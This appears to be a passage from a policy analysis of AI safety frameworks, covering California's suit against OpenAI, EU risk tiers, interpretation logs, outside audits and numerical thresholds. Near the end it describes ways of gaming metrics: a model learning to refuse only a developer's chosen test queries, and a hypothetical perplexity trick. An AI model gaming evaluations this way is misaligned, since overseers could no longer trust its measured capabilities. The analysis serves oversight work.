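California's first major case came from the Hugging Face incident. The state's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation in August, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate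 safeguards and monitoring.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. A court could find a nuisance without deciding what any term in OpenAI's framework means. The deception claim may bear more directly on wording, because courts usually ask how a reasonable reader would understand a statement rather than what its author meant. OpenAI's February explanation of what it meant by its misalignment safeguards would then matter less.

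California's government also wants stronger rules. On 18 November the Governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks. CBS News describes the bill as setting "speed limits" (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). If the state wrote the standards, courts would at least have a text that the defendant had not drafted.

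### Europe's risk tiers and OpenAI's second document

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how to word thresholds than the American laws do. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each of the main risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

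OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet both the Code and SB 53. The cybersecurity part has three tiers, and the top one repeats the Critical threshold of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI has since declared that Astra meets that threshold, so under the Code it would need to add a fourth tier that the model has not reached. In biology, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" seems hard to measure without a further figure, which OpenAI may have set internally.

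OpenAI has two documents, and it designates the newer one as its framework under SB 53. It keeps the older one, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If that designation determines which document binds the company, OpenAI can be fined for breaking the newer document but not the older one.

The difference matters because the newer document leaves out the two passages that caused the most trouble in 2026. It does not require OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the top cybersecurity tier, or to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a High model. It includes tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of these exploratory. The Midas Project based its February complaint on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI could now answer a similar complaint by pointing to the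 newer document.

That answer might fail. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition too. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to the older one for details on who decides on releases. Whichever document the state treats as official, a false claim by OpenAI that it followed the Preparedness Framework could still be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

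The second document is weaker than the first in some ways, but it covers smaller disasters and requires OpenAI to document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If OpenAI published those conditions before a launch, outsiders would know what result would have changed its mind. The document mentions the rule-out test only as something OpenAI has done in the past "out of an abundance of caution", so a court could hardly enforce it as a promise.

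A company could remove much of the doubt with one sentence stating that the stricter document applies wherever the two conflict. Commercial contracts often specify which document takes precedence.

### Fixing the meaning before a launch

The easiest remedy is to publish interpretations early. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to explain a change after making it. A framework could instead require the developer to explain a new reading 30 days before relying on it, and to follow the stricter reading in the meantime. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to add misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or postpone the launch by a month. The rule would sometimes delay a harmless product, and competitors might learn from an early notice what was coming. A developer could reduce both problems by looking for ambiguities when no launch is near.

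A developer could also log each reading of a threshold, recording the term, the evidence, the reading it chose, the main alternative it rejected and who decided. Judges similarly publish opinions, and later judges have to follow them or explain why not. If OpenAI had kept such a log, it would have had to state which part of the Critical threshold the July prototype failed to meet. Readers could have compared that entry with the broader reading OpenAI applied to Astra five weeks later.

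Some log entries would contain details useful to attackers. SB 53 has a workable rule for this: a developer that redacts a published document must describe the nature of the redaction, give the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. A log would still depend on the honesty of the people who write it. Its main value is that a company could not change its reading of a word between March and June without the change being visible.

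The rule-out default, which Anthropic adopted in 2024 and later dropped for AI research, addresses uncertainty about evidence more than uncertainty about wording. It would have settled the dispute over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2, but not the question of whether "two years of progress" referred to AI as a whole or to researchers' productivity. A framework can extend the default to wording by requiring the company to apply the more protective of two reasonable readings until it amends the text.

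### An outside reviewer

Under all of these measures, the developer still interprets the threshold. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and evaluate their practices against company policies, regulations and industry best practice. They grade audits into four levels by how much confidence each can give. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

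Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to define their own measures and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". An auditor with that freedom could report that Heron's uplift was significant even though the developer's own bar for "significant" was higher. The Illinois act permits such a finding but does not require the auditor to make one.

Each finding in the proposed yearly audit would come with the assumptions it rests on, and would lapse when one of them stopped being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people moving between jobs in auditing and at AI companies, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company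 they examine. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

If a reviewer could block a model's release, a mistaken or slow reviewer could hold up useful products, and companies would try hard to choose a compliant one. A company could ignore a reviewer who could only publish an opinion, but publication can still have some influence. Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published its doubts, although the company had other reasons to do so.

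A middle course would let the reviewer's reading stand unless the company's board publicly overrules it and gives its reasons before the release. The board would keep control of its product, but it could no longer rely on an interpretation that nobody outside the company had examined. The reviewer would also need to hear the best case against release from a staff member or another outsider assigned to make it. Although the FISC had full power to reject the government's reading of "relevant", it heard almost nobody argue against that reading for seven years.

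### Redrafting "significantly help"

Heron's developer could adopt Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" and add clauses that limit how it may be read. Congress did something similar in 2015, when it kept the word "relevant" in Section 215 but required a specific selection term.

1. The comparison group may use any book or website, but no generative AI.
2. Before the trial, the developer registers a harmless task and the number of attempts allowed, and afterwards compares the shares of volunteers who complete it.
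3. Help is significant if that share rises by at least ten percentage points, or at least doubles when fewer than one in ten succeed without the model. These figures expire after a year unless the developer renews them and gives reasons.
4. If the plausible range of results includes a significant increase, or if there is no valid trial, the developer applies the safeguards.
5. The developer may always apply safeguards that these clauses do not require. To omit safeguards that they do require, it must publish its reasons, its evidence and the name of the person who decided, 30 days before release.

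In Heron's first trial, the uplift was plausibly anywhere from −1 to 19 points. If the threshold said only "significantly help", the developer could defend concluding either that Heron met it or that it didn't. The redraft requires safeguards for Heron because that range includes ten points.

The default would catch many harmless models in small trials. Suppose Heron gave no help at all and the true success rate in both groups was 12%. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about

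1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09,

or nine points. The developer could clear Heron only if the group with the model did no more than about one point better, and chance alone would produce a larger gap nearly half the time. With 300 people in each group the margin falls to about five points, and a useless model would fail to clear only about 4% of the time. The developer would therefore have to choose between paying for 600 volunteers and paying for safeguards that might be unnecessary.

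The redraft would also have given a clear answer in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In that trial, 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, so the doubling test applies. The group with AI did slightly worse, with four successes against five, but these numbers were too small to rule out a doubling. A developer bound by these clauses would have had to apply safeguards or publish its case for leaving them out. Some biologists would call that excessive because AI produced no visible gain on the main measure, and they could direct their objection at a specific clause.

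The fifth clause still lets a developer add safeguards at its own discretion, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when the model had scored below the company's numerical threshold. The developer must give notice and reasons if it reduces them.

Some terms are still elastic. Somebody has to decide whether a trial is "valid" and whether a harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and the developer could pick a task on which its model is weak. To guard against this, an outside reviewer could approve the task before the trial starts. The clauses also suit trials with novices much better than trials with teams of experts, because no developer could recruit enough experts. For the threshold on novel weapons, the fourth clause would in effect switch the safeguards on and keep them on unless somebody devised a better kind of evidence.

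### What precision costs

A developer that must meet a numerical threshold will try to meet it with as little effort as possible. xAI's framework of August 2025 contains some of the clearest figures in the industry. It sets a limit on lying, from which xAI exempted its coding model a week later, and a goal of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on dangerous subjects. Outsiders can easily understand that goal, but xAI chooses the queries, and a model could learn to refuse those while answering others worded differently. The figure is also based on one attempt per query. If 5% of independent attempts got through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

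A single number for a model's general ability would raise similar problems. Suppose AI developers agreed to limit how capable a model could become without further safeguards, and used perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, to measure capability.

To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each word that actually comes next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

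perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.8 words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would require further safeguards for any model that scored below it. Such a limit is appealing because the test takes few resources, gives a continuous scale, and doesn't require anyone to decide what "meaningful" means.

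But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to the limit could therefore stop improving prediction and put its computing power into reinforcement learning.

A developer might also game the measure itself. In a hypothetical case, it could train a model to reserve half of its probability for meaningless symbols, then filter those symbols out before users saw them. The probability of every real word would halve, so the perplexity would double. The model would look far less advanced, but its users would notice no difference. An evaluator with access to the filter could detect this particular trick, which is another reason to give reviewers access to more than test scores.

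Even so, critics can look for specific faults in a numerical limit before anyone adopts it, and competitors can test it on their own models. They could do neither with a proposal to limit models that "significantly exceed" human ability.

Precise wording also leaves gaps. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that helped cause 20 separate attacks with ten victims each would do more harm than one that helped cause a single attack with 60 victims, yet none of the 20 attacks would pass the 50-person threshold. The redrafted clause addresses this by keeping the open phrase as a backstop, so that staff can still act if they find a danger the trial did not measure.

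Numerical thresholds also become obsolete. Developers now get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. Few developers have submitted their own thresholds to a comparable yearly outside review.
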